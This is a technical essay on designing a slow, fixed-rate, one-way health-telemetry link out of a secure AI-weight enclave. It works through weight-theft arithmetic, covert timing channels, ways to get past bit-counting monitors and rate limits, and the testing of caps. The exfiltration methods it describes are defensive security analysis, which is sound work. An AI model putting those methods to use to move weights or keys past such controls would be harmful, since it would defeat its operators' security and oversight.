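| Failures | Number | Where the record would show them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an XID code | 10 | Fault class | About a minute |
| GPU hardware, no code | 3 | State or fault class, if software counts the GPUs that report | A few minutes |
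| Fail-slow | 4 | Speed, if the site records the time per training step | Up to 13 minutes |
| Unexplained | 4 | Possibly nowhere | Unknown |

The record would certainly have shown 10 of the 21 and might have shown 17. The missing measurements are a weakness of the internal monitoring, since a summary can't include a fault that nobody detected. Operators should therefore count failures that the internal software missed separately from failures that it found but the record didn't show, because only the second kind is a reason to send more data.

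The last row shows a gap in the four-byte design. If a job stops because of its own software, every node remains in service and looks healthy. An operations desk reading this record might have noticed nothing during Lablup's 35 hours of failed automatic restarts. One extra byte for the whole cluster would close the gap and increase the record from 50,000 to 50,001 bytes. Like the tones from Deep Space 1, the byte would indicate only how urgently the site needs help. Staff or software inside the site would set it.

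Even if the record showed all 21 past failures when they were replayed, it could still miss up to 13% of future ones, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failures without a miss (author's arithmetic). A cluster of 12,500 nodes might have that many in two or three days, whereas Lablup's would take about five months. Lablup could add artificial faults, such as unplugging a network cable or limiting a GPU's clock frequency, although these tend to be cleaner than real ones.

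How much a missed fault matters depends on who has to act on it. If the scheduler inside has already moved the job to a spare node, the operations desk loses nothing by learning of the fault late. If the repair needs a part that isn't on site, each day the record is late delays the repair by a day.

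## Setting and enforcing a fixed outbound rate

The four-byte-per-node record needs about 6.7 kbit/s, which is the lowest useful speed for its link. The highest speed a site can tolerate depends on how long a thief would need to send the model weights out:

**theft time = weight size ÷ (compression factor × total outbound rate)**

The formula assumes that a thief can use every bit that leaves, including packet headers, padding and the record itself. A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this can make them 16 to 100 times smaller, so the calculation needs a safety factor. The table shows theft times for 1 TB of weights (author's arithmetic).

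| Total outbound rate | No compression | Safety factor of 16 | Safety factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 Mbit/s (raw metrics from 100,000 GPUs) | 2.2 days | 3.3 hours | 32 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |
| 9,600 bit/s | 26 years | 1.7 years | 96 days |

Brown and colleagues use a similar formula but count only the fraction of a public service's output in which a thief could hide data. For telemetry, this would underestimate the possible leak, because an intruder who took over the sending machine could replace the whole stream with stolen data.

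A longer theft gives the defenders more chances to notice it. If they have the same probability p of detecting the thief each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, where T is the theft time in days. Assuming a 1% chance of detection per day, a theft that takes 2.2 days succeeds 98% of the time, one that takes 93 days succeeds 39% of the time, and one that takes 1.7 years almost never does (author's arithmetic). The constant probability is a simplification. An intruder who has gone unnoticed for two months may be good at hiding, so a site shouldn't rely heavily on detection in the later days.

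A small file can be sent out much sooner. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post that accompanies the *Haiku to Opus* paper, gives the example of a company that runs a public model with a private adapter, a small add-on that specializes the model. Adapters are typically 10 to 200 MB. At 9,600 bit/s, sending a 100 MB adapter would take 23 hours (author's arithmetic), so a site with a secret adapter needs other defenses.

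### Adding up every way out

The rate in the formula is the total for all links at all sites that hold the weights. If five sites each have a copy and each allows 1 Mbit/s out, a thief can take a different fifth of the weights from each site, and the time needed to steal them uncompressed falls from 93 days to about 19 (author's arithmetic). Separate budgets for telemetry, model output and remote logins help with planning, but a thief can use them all at once.

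How much the health link matters therefore depends on how much other data leaves the site. If a site sends out 1 Mbit/s of model output, adding a 9,600 bit/s health link shortens the theft time from 93 days to 92. Adding the raw metrics at 42 Mbit/s instead shortens it to 2.2 days (author's arithmetic). Reducing the record from 6.7 kbit/s to 3 kbit/s at this site would barely change the theft time, so the designers' time would be better spent on the model output.

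The operator of a large public service has even less reason to shrink the record. The post gives a rough guess that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, which averages 93 Mbit/s (author's arithmetic). A commenter on the post estimates 1 to 10 TB per data center per day. The health link is negligible next to either figure. It has a large effect only at sites that send out little else, such as one where models do research in-house.

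### Choosing a rate from both sides

A site can rearrange the formula to find the most it can allow:

**highest total rate = weight size ÷ (compression factor × required theft time)**

Thiergart and colleagues let each organization decide how long it should take for its weights to leak out. A site that wants at least 90 days for 1 TB of weights, with a safety factor of 100, can send out at most 10.3 kbit/s in total (author's arithmetic). The health link can use at most what remains of this after all other outputs are subtracted. If nothing else leaves the site, the link's speed has to be between 6.7 and 10.3 kbit/s. A speed of 9,600 bit/s fits this range and has long been standard for serial lines, which send bits one after another over a simple cable.

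If other outputs reduce the upper limit to below 6.7 kbit/s, the record has to be made smaller or sent less often. Sending it every five minutes would take 1.3 kbit/s, and the list of the 32 newest faults takes only 17 bit/s (author's arithmetic).

At 9,600 bit/s, the link carries 72,000 bytes a minute. The table breaks this total down for a link that uses 1,500-byte packets and IPsec, a standard way to encrypt network traffic. The record includes the extra byte that shows how urgently the site needs help (author's arithmetic).

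| Use | Bytes per minute | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summary record | 50,001 | 6,667 bit/s |
| Framing, 58 bytes on each of 48 packets | 2,784 | 371 bit/s |
| Events, or padding when there are none | 19,215 | 2,562 bit/s |

The record would leave about 2.9 kbit/s spare before framing, but the actual figure depends on the hardware. Many serial lines add a start bit and a stop bit to every eight bits of data, which reduces the 72,000 bytes to 57,600 and leaves 7,600 bytes for framing and events (author's arithmetic). A synchronous line, whose two ends share a clock, avoids most of this loss.

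Smaller packets arrive sooner but use more of the link's capacity for overhead. At this speed, a 1,500-byte packet takes 1.25 seconds to send, and framing adds about 4% to the data it carries. With 576-byte packets, the time falls to half a second and the overhead rises to 11%. Packets of 9,000 bytes reduce the overhead to under 1%, but each takes 7.5 seconds to send (author's arithmetic for the times).

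The record occupies the line for 42 seconds of every minute, so an event that arrives just after the record starts could wait that long. If the sender reserves every fourth packet for events, an event waits at most about five seconds for the next event packet, and the record still fits within the minute (author's arithmetic). The urgency byte should come first in the record.

### Caps, token buckets and fixed-rate sending

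A plain cap sets a maximum speed. The sender can transmit at 9,600 bit/s, more slowly or not at all.

A token bucket limits the long-run total but allows bursts. A counter gains tokens at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum, and each bit sent uses up one token. When the counter reaches zero, the sender has to wait. The total is therefore bounded over any period of t seconds:

**bits sent ≤ bucket size + refill rate × t**

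A bucket of 4.1 million tokens could hold enough for a burst of 2,000 events of 256 bytes each, which a 1 Mbit/s line would send in about four seconds. The burst would add only half a megabyte to what a thief could take, or about one two-millionth of a terabyte (author's arithmetic), so it hardly affects the theft time. But a burst needs a line faster than the long-run rate, so the limit depends on a counter rather than on the line's physical speed. If an intruder disables the counter, data can leave at the full 1 Mbit/s.

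With fixed-rate sending, packets of the same size leave at the same intervals whatever happens in the cluster, and padding fills them when there is nothing to report. This prevents a leak that a cap or a token bucket allows. Suppose an intruder inside the cluster has an accomplice who taps the cable outside but can't decrypt the traffic. Under either of those methods, the intruder can send a message in some seconds and stay silent in others. The accomplice reads one bit per second from the pattern and has a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes (author's arithmetic). Even without an intruder, anyone watching the cable can tell from a burst that something has gone wrong. An encrypted fixed-rate stream looks the same to them during a power failure as during normal operation.

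Fixed-rate sending does nothing about the packets' contents, so the record still needs its format checks.

A fixed rate can also hide theft, because an intruder can replace the padding with stolen data without changing the volume. If traffic varied, a sudden increase could warn the defenders. The site should require the padding to have a fixed pattern, such as all zeros, and the receiver should check it after decryption. The intruder would then have to compromise the receiver too, or hide the data in the record and events.

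**A standard for IPsec.** *RFC 9347* (Hopps), a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes fixed-rate sending for internet traffic encrypted with IPsec. The user sets a bandwidth and a packet size, and the bandwidth divided by the size gives the number of packets per second. The sender fills each packet with waiting data, splitting long messages and combining short ones. It can send a packet containing only padding, even partway through a long message, so slow processing doesn't have to delay the next transmission.

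Combining messages greatly reduces overhead for small events. An older IPsec method also padded packets but put only one message in each, so a 256-byte event in a 1,500-byte packet had 1,190 bytes of overhead, compared with about 10 under the newer method. With the older method, 2,000 events would take well over two hours on the health link (author's arithmetic).

The standard has a fixed-rate mode and a congestion-controlled mode, and only the fixed-rate mode suits this purpose. In the congestion-controlled mode, the sender slows down when the network is busy. Hopps accepts that an observer can see these changes and considers them harmless as long as the protected traffic doesn't cause the congestion, but an intruder who could load the network might cause it deliberately. The fixed-rate mode requires the operator to control the whole path, so the health link needs its own line. The standard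 also warns that the packet header's congestion bits are unencrypted and could carry hidden data, and it recommends leaving that feature off by default.

### How slow is slow enough

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, gives numeric thresholds for channels that let a program pass information in violation of the security policy. It calls anything over 100 bits per second "high", since many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings and recommends that systems be able to audit those that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

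These thresholds don't carry over well to a health link. A channel of 1 bit per second would need over 250,000 years to leak a terabyte, but only about four minutes to leak a 256-bit key (author's arithmetic). Each node can also stay under the thresholds while the cluster as a whole exceeds them. A node that switches between two temperature bands each minute leaks 1 bit in 60 seconds, far below the level for auditing, but 12,500 nodes doing this together would leak 208 bits per second, which is high under the 1985 guideline (author's arithmetic).

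A 1993 guide from the National Computer Security Center, part of *The Rainbow Books*, advises evaluators to consider such combined channels, although the government's criteria didn't require it. It also explains how to measure a channel's capacity by using the fastest operations, assuming no interference from other programs, and ignoring the time the two parties need to synchronize. An estimate based on normal, noisy operation would be too low.

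The guide offers several ways to slow a channel, such as adding delays or running extra programs that create random activity. The extra programs could remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's bandwidth, but they would also reduce the system's performance somewhat. A 75% reduction would increase the time needed to leak a key from four minutes to 17 (author's arithmetic). Fixed-rate sending is much more effective against timing leaks because it removes the variation that the accomplice reads.

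The current US catalog of security controls no longer gives a maximum rate for covert channels. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, each organization sets its own maximum and reduces its covert channels to that rate. A site therefore has to justify its limit based on the secrets it wants to protect.

### When 2,000 nodes fail at once

If a power fault takes down 2,000 nodes at once, the next record is still the usual size and shows 2,000 nodes not reporting. But the site may also send events, which are separate messages with details of each fault, such as its exact time and error codes. At 256 bytes each, 2,000 events total 512,000 bytes. Sending them over the spare 2.9 kbit/s takes 23 minutes, or 27 minutes with IPsec framing (author's arithmetic).

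If the sender transmits events in order of arrival, the event that explains the rest, such as the loss of a power feed, may be near the end. The delay is worse if the 2,000 nodes restart and fail again every minute for an hour, because the link can carry only about 86 of the 2,000 new events each minute. At the end of that hour, the queue would take another 22 hours to clear (author's arithmetic), and an engineer outside would be reading about failures from the day before.

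The remedies all reduce or reorder what the sender transmits, while the rate stays the same (author's arithmetic, before framing).

| Method | Bytes to send | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Every event in order of arrival | 512,000 | 23 minutes |
| 32-byte events instead of 256 | 64,000 | 3 minutes |
| One event per rack of 18 nodes | 28,672 | 78 seconds |
| Most urgent event first | 256 | Under a second for that event |

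Faults that need someone outside to act, such as a lost power feed or a cooling failure, should be reported first. A single broken GPU can wait, because software inside the cluster has already moved its job. The machine that builds the record should assign the priorities. If the nodes assigned their own, an intruder could mark thousands of invented faults as urgent and delay the real ones.

When many nodes in a rack fail within the same few seconds, the sender combines the failures into one event with the number of failed nodes and the most common fault code. This loses little information because the record already shows the state of every node. The sender has to wait briefly to see which faults belong together, so it should send the most urgent class of faults without waiting.

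**Overwriting stale data.** The sender keeps one slot for each rack instead of a queue, and a new event replaces any unsent one in the same slot. With 695 racks, the backlog cannot exceed 8 minutes, however long the failures continue (author's arithmetic). However, a fault can appear and disappear without anyone outside learning of it. Each slot should therefore include a count of the events it has overwritten, and the database inside keeps them all. An urgent event should stay in its slot until the sender has transmitted it, so that a minor fault in the same rack cannot erase it.

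Shorter events also help with security, because an event of 256 unrestricted bytes has room for eight 256-bit keys (author's arithmetic). Events need the same fixed fields and checks as the record, and 32 bytes are probably enough for a time, a location and a few codes. A site that never acts on the events should send only the record.

### Software, a switch or a slow wire

The strength of a cap depends on what an attacker has to take over to get past it. The limits in the first three rows of the table are assumed to control a line capable of 1 Gbit/s. The last column shows how quickly an attacker who has defeated the limit could send out 1 TB without compressing it (author's assessment and arithmetic).

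| Where the limit is | What the attacker must compromise | Time for 1 TB afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the cluster's nodes | Nothing more, if the attacker already controls the nodes | 2.2 hours |
| Program on a separate gateway computer | The gateway's operating system or an administrator's account | 2.2 hours |
| Setting in a network switch | The switch's management account or its firmware | 2.2 hours |
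| Serial port whose speed software can change, up to 115,200 bit/s | The computer that sets the speed | 2.2 years |
| Line with its speed fixed in hardware at 9,600 bit/s | The hardware itself, by changing it on site or during manufacture | 26 years, until someone changes the hardware |

A rate limit enforced on the nodes themselves protects only against accidents. Enforcing it on a gateway or switch means an attacker must break into another machine, but a single stolen password or an administrator's typing error may be enough to disable the limit. An attacker then needs only a couple of hours to send the data out.

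The slow wire is much better because its limit holds even if an attacker controls every computer in the building. A designer should check that the hardware fixes the speed. Ordinary serial ports often let software choose among several speeds, so a separate device that the sending computer can't reconfigure should set the timing.

A line with a hardware rate limit can't carry model output that needs more bandwidth, and changing its rate requires replacing equipment. Neither is a serious problem for a health record of known size. For a busy public service, the limit on the total outbound rate will probably have to depend on switches or other configurable equipment. A slow health line is then less useful, because an attacker would choose the faster route.

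Several limits in series are stronger than one, since an attacker has to defeat them all. For encryption between sites, the SL5 draft requires two encryptors from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product isn't enough to break the protection. A site could likewise use rate limiters from different suppliers in series. For measurement, Redwood Research suggests splitting the signal on the outgoing fiber and feeding it to several independent monitors, some of them made by unusual manufacturing processes to avoid a shared hardware backdoor. A device that only counts bits is simple enough to build from scratch, and it can show the total on an attached display without a network connection of its own.

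The monitors can count the bits correctly and still miss a message that a compromised sender encodes by shifting packets a few milliseconds. Redwood Research notes that preventing this may also require securing the computers that operate the cable. For the health link, the simplest solution is a small output device that holds finished packets and releases them by its own clock. If a packet arrives late, the device must send padding, because a gap would also be a signal.

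### Testing the cap

The control that the SL5 draft builds on requires organizations to run exfiltration tests and lets them decide how often. A site should test before the link enters service, after every change to its hardware or firmware, and at regular intervals. The tests below are the author's proposal.

1. **Maximum rate.** Testers use the sending computer to push random data out as fast as they can, while a separate device outside counts the bits. At 9,600 bit/s, no more than 4.32 MB should leave in an hour and 103.68 MB in a day. Random data is necessary because a device that compresses traffic could make ordinary files appear to exceed the limit.
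2. **Stolen passwords.** Testers get administrator access to the sender and any switch on the path, then try to raise the speed. On a hardware-limited line, they should fail.
3. **Timing.** Testers record the packets' sizes and times on a normal day and again while they simulate 2,000 failures. If statistical software can tell the two recordings apart, the link is leaking information.
4. **Power loss and faults.** Testers switch off each device that enforces the limit. The line should go silent, never fall back to an unlimited connection.
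5. **Other ways out.** Testers start from a node and look for any path that avoids the link, such as the management controllers' network, the building's control system or a forgotten maintenance modem.

The last test may matter most, because even a perfect 9,600 bit/s line offers no protection if a network port is open beside it. Laboratory results are not enough for the other tests either. The catalog entry *SC-31(3) Measure Bandwidth In Operational Environments* on myctrl.tools explains that a covert channel's bandwidth can differ greatly between a laboratory and the system's real surroundings.

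### Keeping account of what has left

Bandwidth accounting is a running total of all data that has crossed the boundary. It should cover every link and any drives that staff carry out. The counters should be kept where neither the cluster nor its administrators can change them.

Fixed-rate sending makes the health link's traffic account very easy to check. Exactly 103.68 MB should leave each day, so even a small surplus means the limiter or the counter is faulty, and a shortage means packets are missing. The account for model output is harder to judge because the output varies. Operators set the cap above normal traffic to allow for busy periods, and a comment on the *Text Compression* post observes that a thief can use this gap without being noticed. The accounts show how large the gap is, so operators can lower a cap that is far higher than the service needs.

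The daily total also isn't enough, because a patient thief can collect the weights over months. The account should show how much data has left since the current weights were created, as a share of their compressed size. For 1 TB of weights and a safety factor of 100, that size is 10 GB, and the health link alone sends about 1% of that per day (author's arithmetic). A site might order a security review at 25% and another at 50%. Redwood Research proposes regularly rearranging the model's internal parts, in ways that don't affect its answers, so that pieces copied on different days wouldn't fit together easily. It's unclear how much this would hinder a capable thief, and a site shouldn't reset its account because of it.

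### Raising the rate in an emergency

During a major outage, engineers outside will want more data, and someone will suggest opening the link for an hour. At 42 Mbit/s, the rate of the raw metrics, an hour lets out 18.9 GB, which the health link would need 182 days to send. That is nearly twice the compressed size of the weights in the example, so the whole model could leak within the hour (author's arithmetic).

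An intruder could also cause the emergency to get the outbound rate raised, since anyone who controls 2,000 nodes can make them stop reporting. For this reason, no program should be able to raise the rate automatically, and staff should be more suspicious of requests to raise it during a large failure.

A modest increase is much less dangerous. Doubling the health link to 19,200 bit/s for a day lets out only one extra day's allowance, or 104 MB. The site could decide in advance never to go higher, and keep the equipment for the faster speed in a locked cabinet.

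Raising the cap should require approval from two people with different interests, such as the head of security and the head of operations. The SL5 draft already requires two people to authorize critical operations on the protected models. Both approvers should know how much the increase would add to the account, and the approval should have an end time. Someone in the building should then make the change by hand and reverse it afterwards, while the independent counters keep running.

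Most emergencies can be handled better without raising the link's outbound rate. Engineers can travel to the site or to a secure office on the same network. If a particular log has to leave, staff can inspect it, copy it to an encrypted drive and carry it out.

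## Sending the summary over a one-way link

A slow line can also be one-way, with hardware that carries data out of the boundary but not back in. The usual device is a data diode, often an optical fiber with only a light source at the inner end and only a light detector at the outer end. A serial line has separate wires for the two directions, so engineers can get a similar effect by leaving out the inbound wire.

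A data diode stops an outside attacker from using the health link to break into the enclave or send commands to malicious software already there. That software also can't confirm which pieces of a stolen file arrived, although it can compensate by sending each piece several times. The diode doesn't reduce how much data a thief can send out, so the site still needs the outbound cap.

At a site that follows the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the link would run from the Weight Enclave to the wider secure network, because the draft prohibits the enclave from connecting to anything beyond that network. The draft also requires all code that runs inside an enclave to be tested and signed, which would include the program that sends the record.

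### Why health data needs few replies

Most network traffic depends on replies. A file with a missing piece is usually useless, so the receiving computer requests the piece again. Losing a node's status record matters less, because the next one arrives a minute later. If the 14:05 record is lost, the dashboard shows the 14:04 values for one more minute. Resending the 14:05 record at 14:07 would achieve little, since the 14:06 record has already arrived.

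A lost message can leave a fault unreported or a running total wrong. If a GPU falls off the bus and comes back within a minute, and the message reporting the fault is lost, the next record may show a healthy node and no later message will report the fault. If the sender transmits only the increases in a total, one missing increase leaves the total too low from then on.

### Pushing instead of scraping

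A Prometheus server outside the boundary can't scrape exporters over a one-way link because its requests can't get in. The scraping has to happen inside, and a program there has to push the results out.

Prometheus can push metrics using a function called remote write. In the Prometheus specification, the sender scrapes the exporters and forwards each reading to another server as a timestamp and a value. In *Send metrics data from Prometheus*, Grafana Labs tells customers to use remote write to send data to its cloud dashboards. In the Prometheus forum thread *Pushing Prometheus metrics through several network layers*, a user who asked how to do this was also advised to use remote write.

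Remote write removes the scrape request, but it runs over HTTP, so the sender still waits for the receiving server to confirm each batch. The two most common industrial protocols, OPC UA and MQTT, are also designed for two-way communication, according to Loke, a former installer of one-way gateways. Gateway makers solve this with a proxy on each side of the gateway. According to slides from MRO, which oversees the reliability of part of North America's power grid, the inner proxy checks the data and translates it for the crossing. The outer proxy reverses the translation and opens a new session with the computers beyond it.

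A general-purpose proxy would be a poor choice for an enclave because it would forward any data it received from Prometheus, including free-text labels. The four-byte-per-node record has no labels, so a small custom program at each end of the link is enough.

| Part of the system | Ordinary arrangement | With a one-way link |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting from nodes | Prometheus scrapes the exporters | The same, entirely inside |
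| Crossing the boundary | Scrape or remote write, with replies | Numbered packets, without replies |
| Names and labels | Text attached to the readings | Lists of nodes and codes, installed outside in advance |
| Outside database | Receives the readings directly | A receiver program rebuilds it from the record |
| Dashboards | Show every metric | Show the record's four fields and the events |

### One record from node to screen

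Suppose a GPU on node 7,201 falls off the bus at 14:04:20. The packet sizes and times below are the author's calculations from the 9,600 bit/s design.

1. At 14:04:30, the Prometheus server inside scrapes the node and finds seven GPUs instead of eight. The node's log contains XID 79, and the scheduler cordons the node.
2. At 14:05:00, the machine that builds the record sets the node's four bytes to "cordoned", "GPU off the bus", "no reading" and "out of service".
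3. The sender divides the record into 35 packets. Each starts with ten bytes for a sequence number, the time, the packet's position in the record and the urgency byte. The status of 358 nodes follows, and node 7,201 is in the 21st packet.
4. The output device releases one encrypted packet every 1.25 seconds. Every fourth packet is reserved for events, so the 21st record packet finishes crossing at about 14:05:34.
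5. The receiver decrypts the packet, checks its format, and looks up the names of the node and codes in its own lists. It writes the values to a Prometheus server outside, with the record's time of 14:05:00.
6. The dashboard shows the node as cordoned about 75 seconds after the fault.

IPsec encryption normally sets up its keys through a two-way exchange, which a one-way link can't carry, so staff have to install keys by hand at both ends and replace them regularly.

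In the fifth step, remote write works normally because the receiver and the database are both outside and can exchange replies. The outside server accepts pushed data only if its operators turn that function on. Trento's *Prometheus Push Mode*, a design record for software that monitors SUSE Linux servers, records the decision to use this function even though Prometheus still labeled it experimental.

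A simpler receiver could publish the latest values on a page for the outside server to scrape, but this can hide a broken link. The page would keep showing the last values it received, and Prometheus would normally stamp every scrape with the current time, so a cluster that had been down for a day would still look healthy. This receiver has to clear its page when new packets stop arriving.

### Making up for lost packets

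A short dedicated cable should lose very few packets. Most losses will probably come from a receiver that is restarting or overloaded. The calculations below are the author's own and assume that the link loses 1% of packets, each independently of the others. The 1% rate is pessimistic, but assuming independence is optimistic because a restarting or overloaded receiver can miss many packets in a row.

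Sequence numbers let the receiver detect lost packets. If packets 1041, 1042 and 1044 arrive, the receiver can tell that 1043 is missing and mark the nodes it covered as out of date. Padding packets need numbers too, or a lost one would go unnoticed and the measured loss rate would be too low.

If the link lost 1% of packets, about 30% of records would lack at least one packet. Each packet is usable alone, so a missing one leaves only 358 nodes with old values. The chance that a given node misses three updates in a row is one in a million.

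**Events** need to be sent more than once. If the sender transmits each event three times, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.01³, also one in a million. At 29 events a day, that means losing one about every 94 years, compared with one every three or four days if each is sent once. The copies need the same event number so that the receiver doesn't count one fault three times.

Losses come in bursts, so three copies sent in quick succession are much less reliable than they would be if losses were independent. A receiver that takes two minutes to restart would miss all three. It is safer to send one copy immediately, another after ten minutes and a third after an hour. Repetition also takes up capacity. When 2,000 nodes fail at once, sending every 32-byte event three times takes ten minutes instead of three.

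Another option is to send the 32 newest faults every minute. Each fault takes four bytes in this list, compared with 32 bytes for a full event, so the list needs only 17 bit/s (32 × 4 × 8 bits ÷ 60 seconds). At 29 faults a day, each fault stays on the list for about 26 hours and is sent nearly 1,600 times. A mass failure would overflow the list, so the site would still need to send separate events on such days.

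The sender should transmit totals as cumulative counters. Suppose a rack has had 40 events and then has two, one and four more. If the sender transmits "+2", "+1" and "+4" and the second message is lost, the outside total is 46 instead of 47, and nothing corrects it. If it transmits 42, 43 and 47, the last message gives the right total even if the others are lost. Only the timing of the missing events is uncertain. A one-byte counter returns to zero after 255, which is harmless as long as fewer than 256 events occur between one received message and the next. The sender should also include a restart number, because a counter that drops to zero after a restart would otherwise look like one that has wrapped around.

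**Forward error correction** adds repair packets that the receiver can use to rebuild missing data packets. In the simplest version, each bit of the repair packet is 1 if an odd number of the data packets have a 1 in that position. For the data packets 1011 and 0110, the repair packet is 1101. If 0110 goes missing, the receiver can restore it by applying the same rule to 1011 and 1101.

One such packet per record would raise the share of complete records from 70% to 95%. A stronger code, such as Reed–Solomon, can add five repair packets and rebuild the record from any 35 of the 40. About three records in a million would then be incomplete, or one every eight months. The repair packets would leave eight packets a minute for events instead of 12, so an event could wait 7.5 seconds to be sent instead of five.

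The status record hardly needs error correction, since it is still usable with a packet missing. Error correction is more useful for data that must arrive whole, such as a weekly capacity report. The receiver should recalculate the repair packets and compare them with the ones that arrived, because an intruder could otherwise use them to carry stolen data.

A site that sends only changes to save capacity also needs to send full snapshots. If a "back in service" message is lost, the node could look broken until its next fault, which at Meta's recent rate is 14 months away on average. An hourly snapshot of all 12,500 nodes would normally correct the error within an hour. The snapshots average 111 bit/s, and the list of four-byte fault entries adds 17 bit/s. The total of 128 bit/s is about one-fiftieth of the full record's 6,667 bit/s, so this design is worth considering for a site with a very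 tight cap.

Snapshots restore the current state but not the history. Owl Cyber Defense (2019), which makes data diodes, advertises software that sends archived readings to fill gaps after an interruption. The software can also rebuild an entire outside database over a single one-way connection. For an enclave, the archive should contain only old summary records. If the receiver is down for eight hours, resending all 480 records in the link's spare capacity would take about 21 hours, while resending one record for each hour of the outage would take 21 minutes. Because the sender gets no report of the outage, someone outside has to phone and ask for the missing hours.

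### What silence means

When the outside screen stops updating, the cluster may have lost power, the sender may have crashed, or someone may have unplugged the receiver. The cause may also be a fault that should be in the record, since telemetry also vanished when GPUs detached at GWDG.

A heartbeat is a message sent regularly to show that its sender still works. On a fixed-rate link, every packet serves as one, including the padding. At 1% loss, an alarm triggered by three missing packets in a row would give about 25 false alarms a year. Waiting for five takes 6.25 seconds and reduces this to one false alarm in 400 years (author's arithmetic). Since real losses come in bursts, 30 seconds is probably a better limit.

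A heartbeat from the output device shows only that the device is running. The receiving side needs separate indicators for the line, the packets and the record to narrow down where a failure occurred. The responses in the table are the author's suggestions.

| What the receiver detects | Likely fault | First response |
|---|---|---|
| No signal on the line | Output device without power, or broken cable | Check building power, then call the site |
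| A signal, but no valid packets | Wrong keys or failing hardware | Check the receiver, then call the site |
| Valid padding, but no records | Machine that builds the record has stopped | Call the site |
| Records whose time doesn't advance | Sender is repeating an old record | Call the site |
| New records with many nodes "not reporting" | Cluster fault, or a fault in the network that collects readings | Read the fault events and call the site |
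| Nothing, and the receiver fails its own test | Receiver | Switch to a spare receiver |

The building's power meter helps with the first row. If data stops arriving over the link while the building still draws its usual power, the cluster is probably running and the fault is in the link. If the power draw drops at the same time, the site has probably lost power.

The receiver can check a record's timestamp only if its clock agrees with the sender's, and the two can't exchange messages over a one-way link to synchronize. A clock that runs fast or slow by 20 parts per million drifts by a minute in about 35 days (author's arithmetic). The receiver can track this slow drift and raise an alarm only for a sudden jump.

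The monitoring software inside may also fail while the machine that builds the record continues to report no problems. Including a small test server in the record can reveal this, and the 35 packets have room for 30 more nodes. Software takes the server offline at the same time every day, and the outside screen should show it as "not reporting" a minute or two later. If it stays "in service", the internal monitoring has stopped working.

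None of these indicators helps against an intruder who controls the sender and transmits convincing healthy records. The site therefore needs a second path that doesn't pass through the same machines, and the simplest is a phone call. At the start of each shift, someone on site could call the operations desk and read out the latest record number and the number of nodes out of service. If the desk's screen shows different figures, the sender or the receiver is wrong. The caller should take the figures from the scheduler's display, never from the machine that builds the record. Operations staff should also call the site whenever the link has been silent for a set time, such as five minutes.

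### Precedents in nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes an acceptable design for protecting computers at nuclear plants. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the current revision. The draft of that revision describes five security levels and places safety systems at Level 4, the most protected. Data may flow only outward, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, preferably through hardware with a transmitter on the protected side and a receiver on the other.

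Nuclear plants committed to installing protective devices between levels by the end of 2012, and NRC's *Description of Milestones 1* accepts either firewalls or diodes.

Waterfall Security's *Securing the Digital Nuclear Generation Perimeter* describes a US nuclear power company that chose one-way gateways. Its plant keeps operating data in a historian, a database of readings over time. The gateway copies the data to a replica on the business network, where staff can monitor the plant in real time without connecting to it. Both this account and the claim in the MRO slides that diodes often run for ten years or more without interruption come from vendors describing their own products. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, also lists analog interfaces as a one-way method. A data center could use an analog interface to send the urgency level as one of a few voltages on a separate wire.

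The closest precedent in size is the emergency data link between US nuclear plants and their regulator, the NRC, although it isn't one-way. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, staff relayed readings to the regulator by voice, which was slow and caused many errors. NRC's *Emergency Response Data System* describes the automatic link that replaced the voice reports. During a declared emergency, the plant's computer sends a short list of measurements every 15 seconds, covering 23 types for a boiling-water reactor and 30 for a pressurized-water reactor (author's count). At an assumed 60 values of 30 bytes each, this is about 1 kbit/s per reactor (author's arithmetic). The regulator used a small fixed list even though it had no need to limit data theft.

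Several details of that system would work well for a GPU cluster:

- Each value has a tag that marks it as good, questionable or bad.
- The receiver stores the descriptions and units, so the plant doesn't have to send them.
- The regulator and the plants test the link every quarter.
- Plants give 30 days' notice of changes that could affect the protocol.
- The link supplements a voice line, as NRC's *External Credential Service for the Emergency Response Data System* explains, and staff can enter readings from phone calls by hand.

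The procedure a nuclear plant uses to connect to the NRC's computer would not work over a one-way link because it depends on replies. The plant requests a connection, waits for acceptance and starts sending only when the NRC's computer signals it to start. If it gets no answer, it tries again every minute, and after five minutes staff notify the NRC. A one-way sender has to start without permission and keep sending continuously.

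The more important difference is that a diode blocks the direction that attacks on an industrial plant would come from, but leaves open the direction that a thief of model weights needs. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), US government guidance for industrial systems, gives the example of a power plant whose managers see no harm in leaked sensor data but serious harm in false or missing data. Such a plant can safely copy its whole historian outward through a diode. At a site with model weights, a link fast enough to copy the full database could also carry the weights out within days, with or without a diode. The site can buy the same equipment and build the same kind of replica, but it must keep the replica small.

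The NRC draft also warns that a diode alone isn't enough, since attackers can get around it through the supply chain, portable drives, wireless connections or physical access. NIST's advice to separate industrial networks from corporate ones and minimize the connections between them also applies to an enclave.

### What the outside reader gives up

An engineer outside can't query the cluster over a one-way link. If the record shows a node as "slow without known cause", the engineer might normally look up its network errors and the time per training step. Instead, someone inside has to run the query and either act on the answer or describe it over the phone. This can take minutes instead of seconds, and at night it depends on who is on duty. A frequent query may justify a new field in the record, but each field permanently uses part of the cap.

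Engineers outside the cluster also can't change the sampling rate. During an intermittent fault, they may want readings every second instead of every 30 seconds. Software inside can increase the rate automatically when a node starts to differ from its peers, and keep the detailed readings in the internal database. But engineers outside can't request the faster rate for a fault the software hasn't detected.

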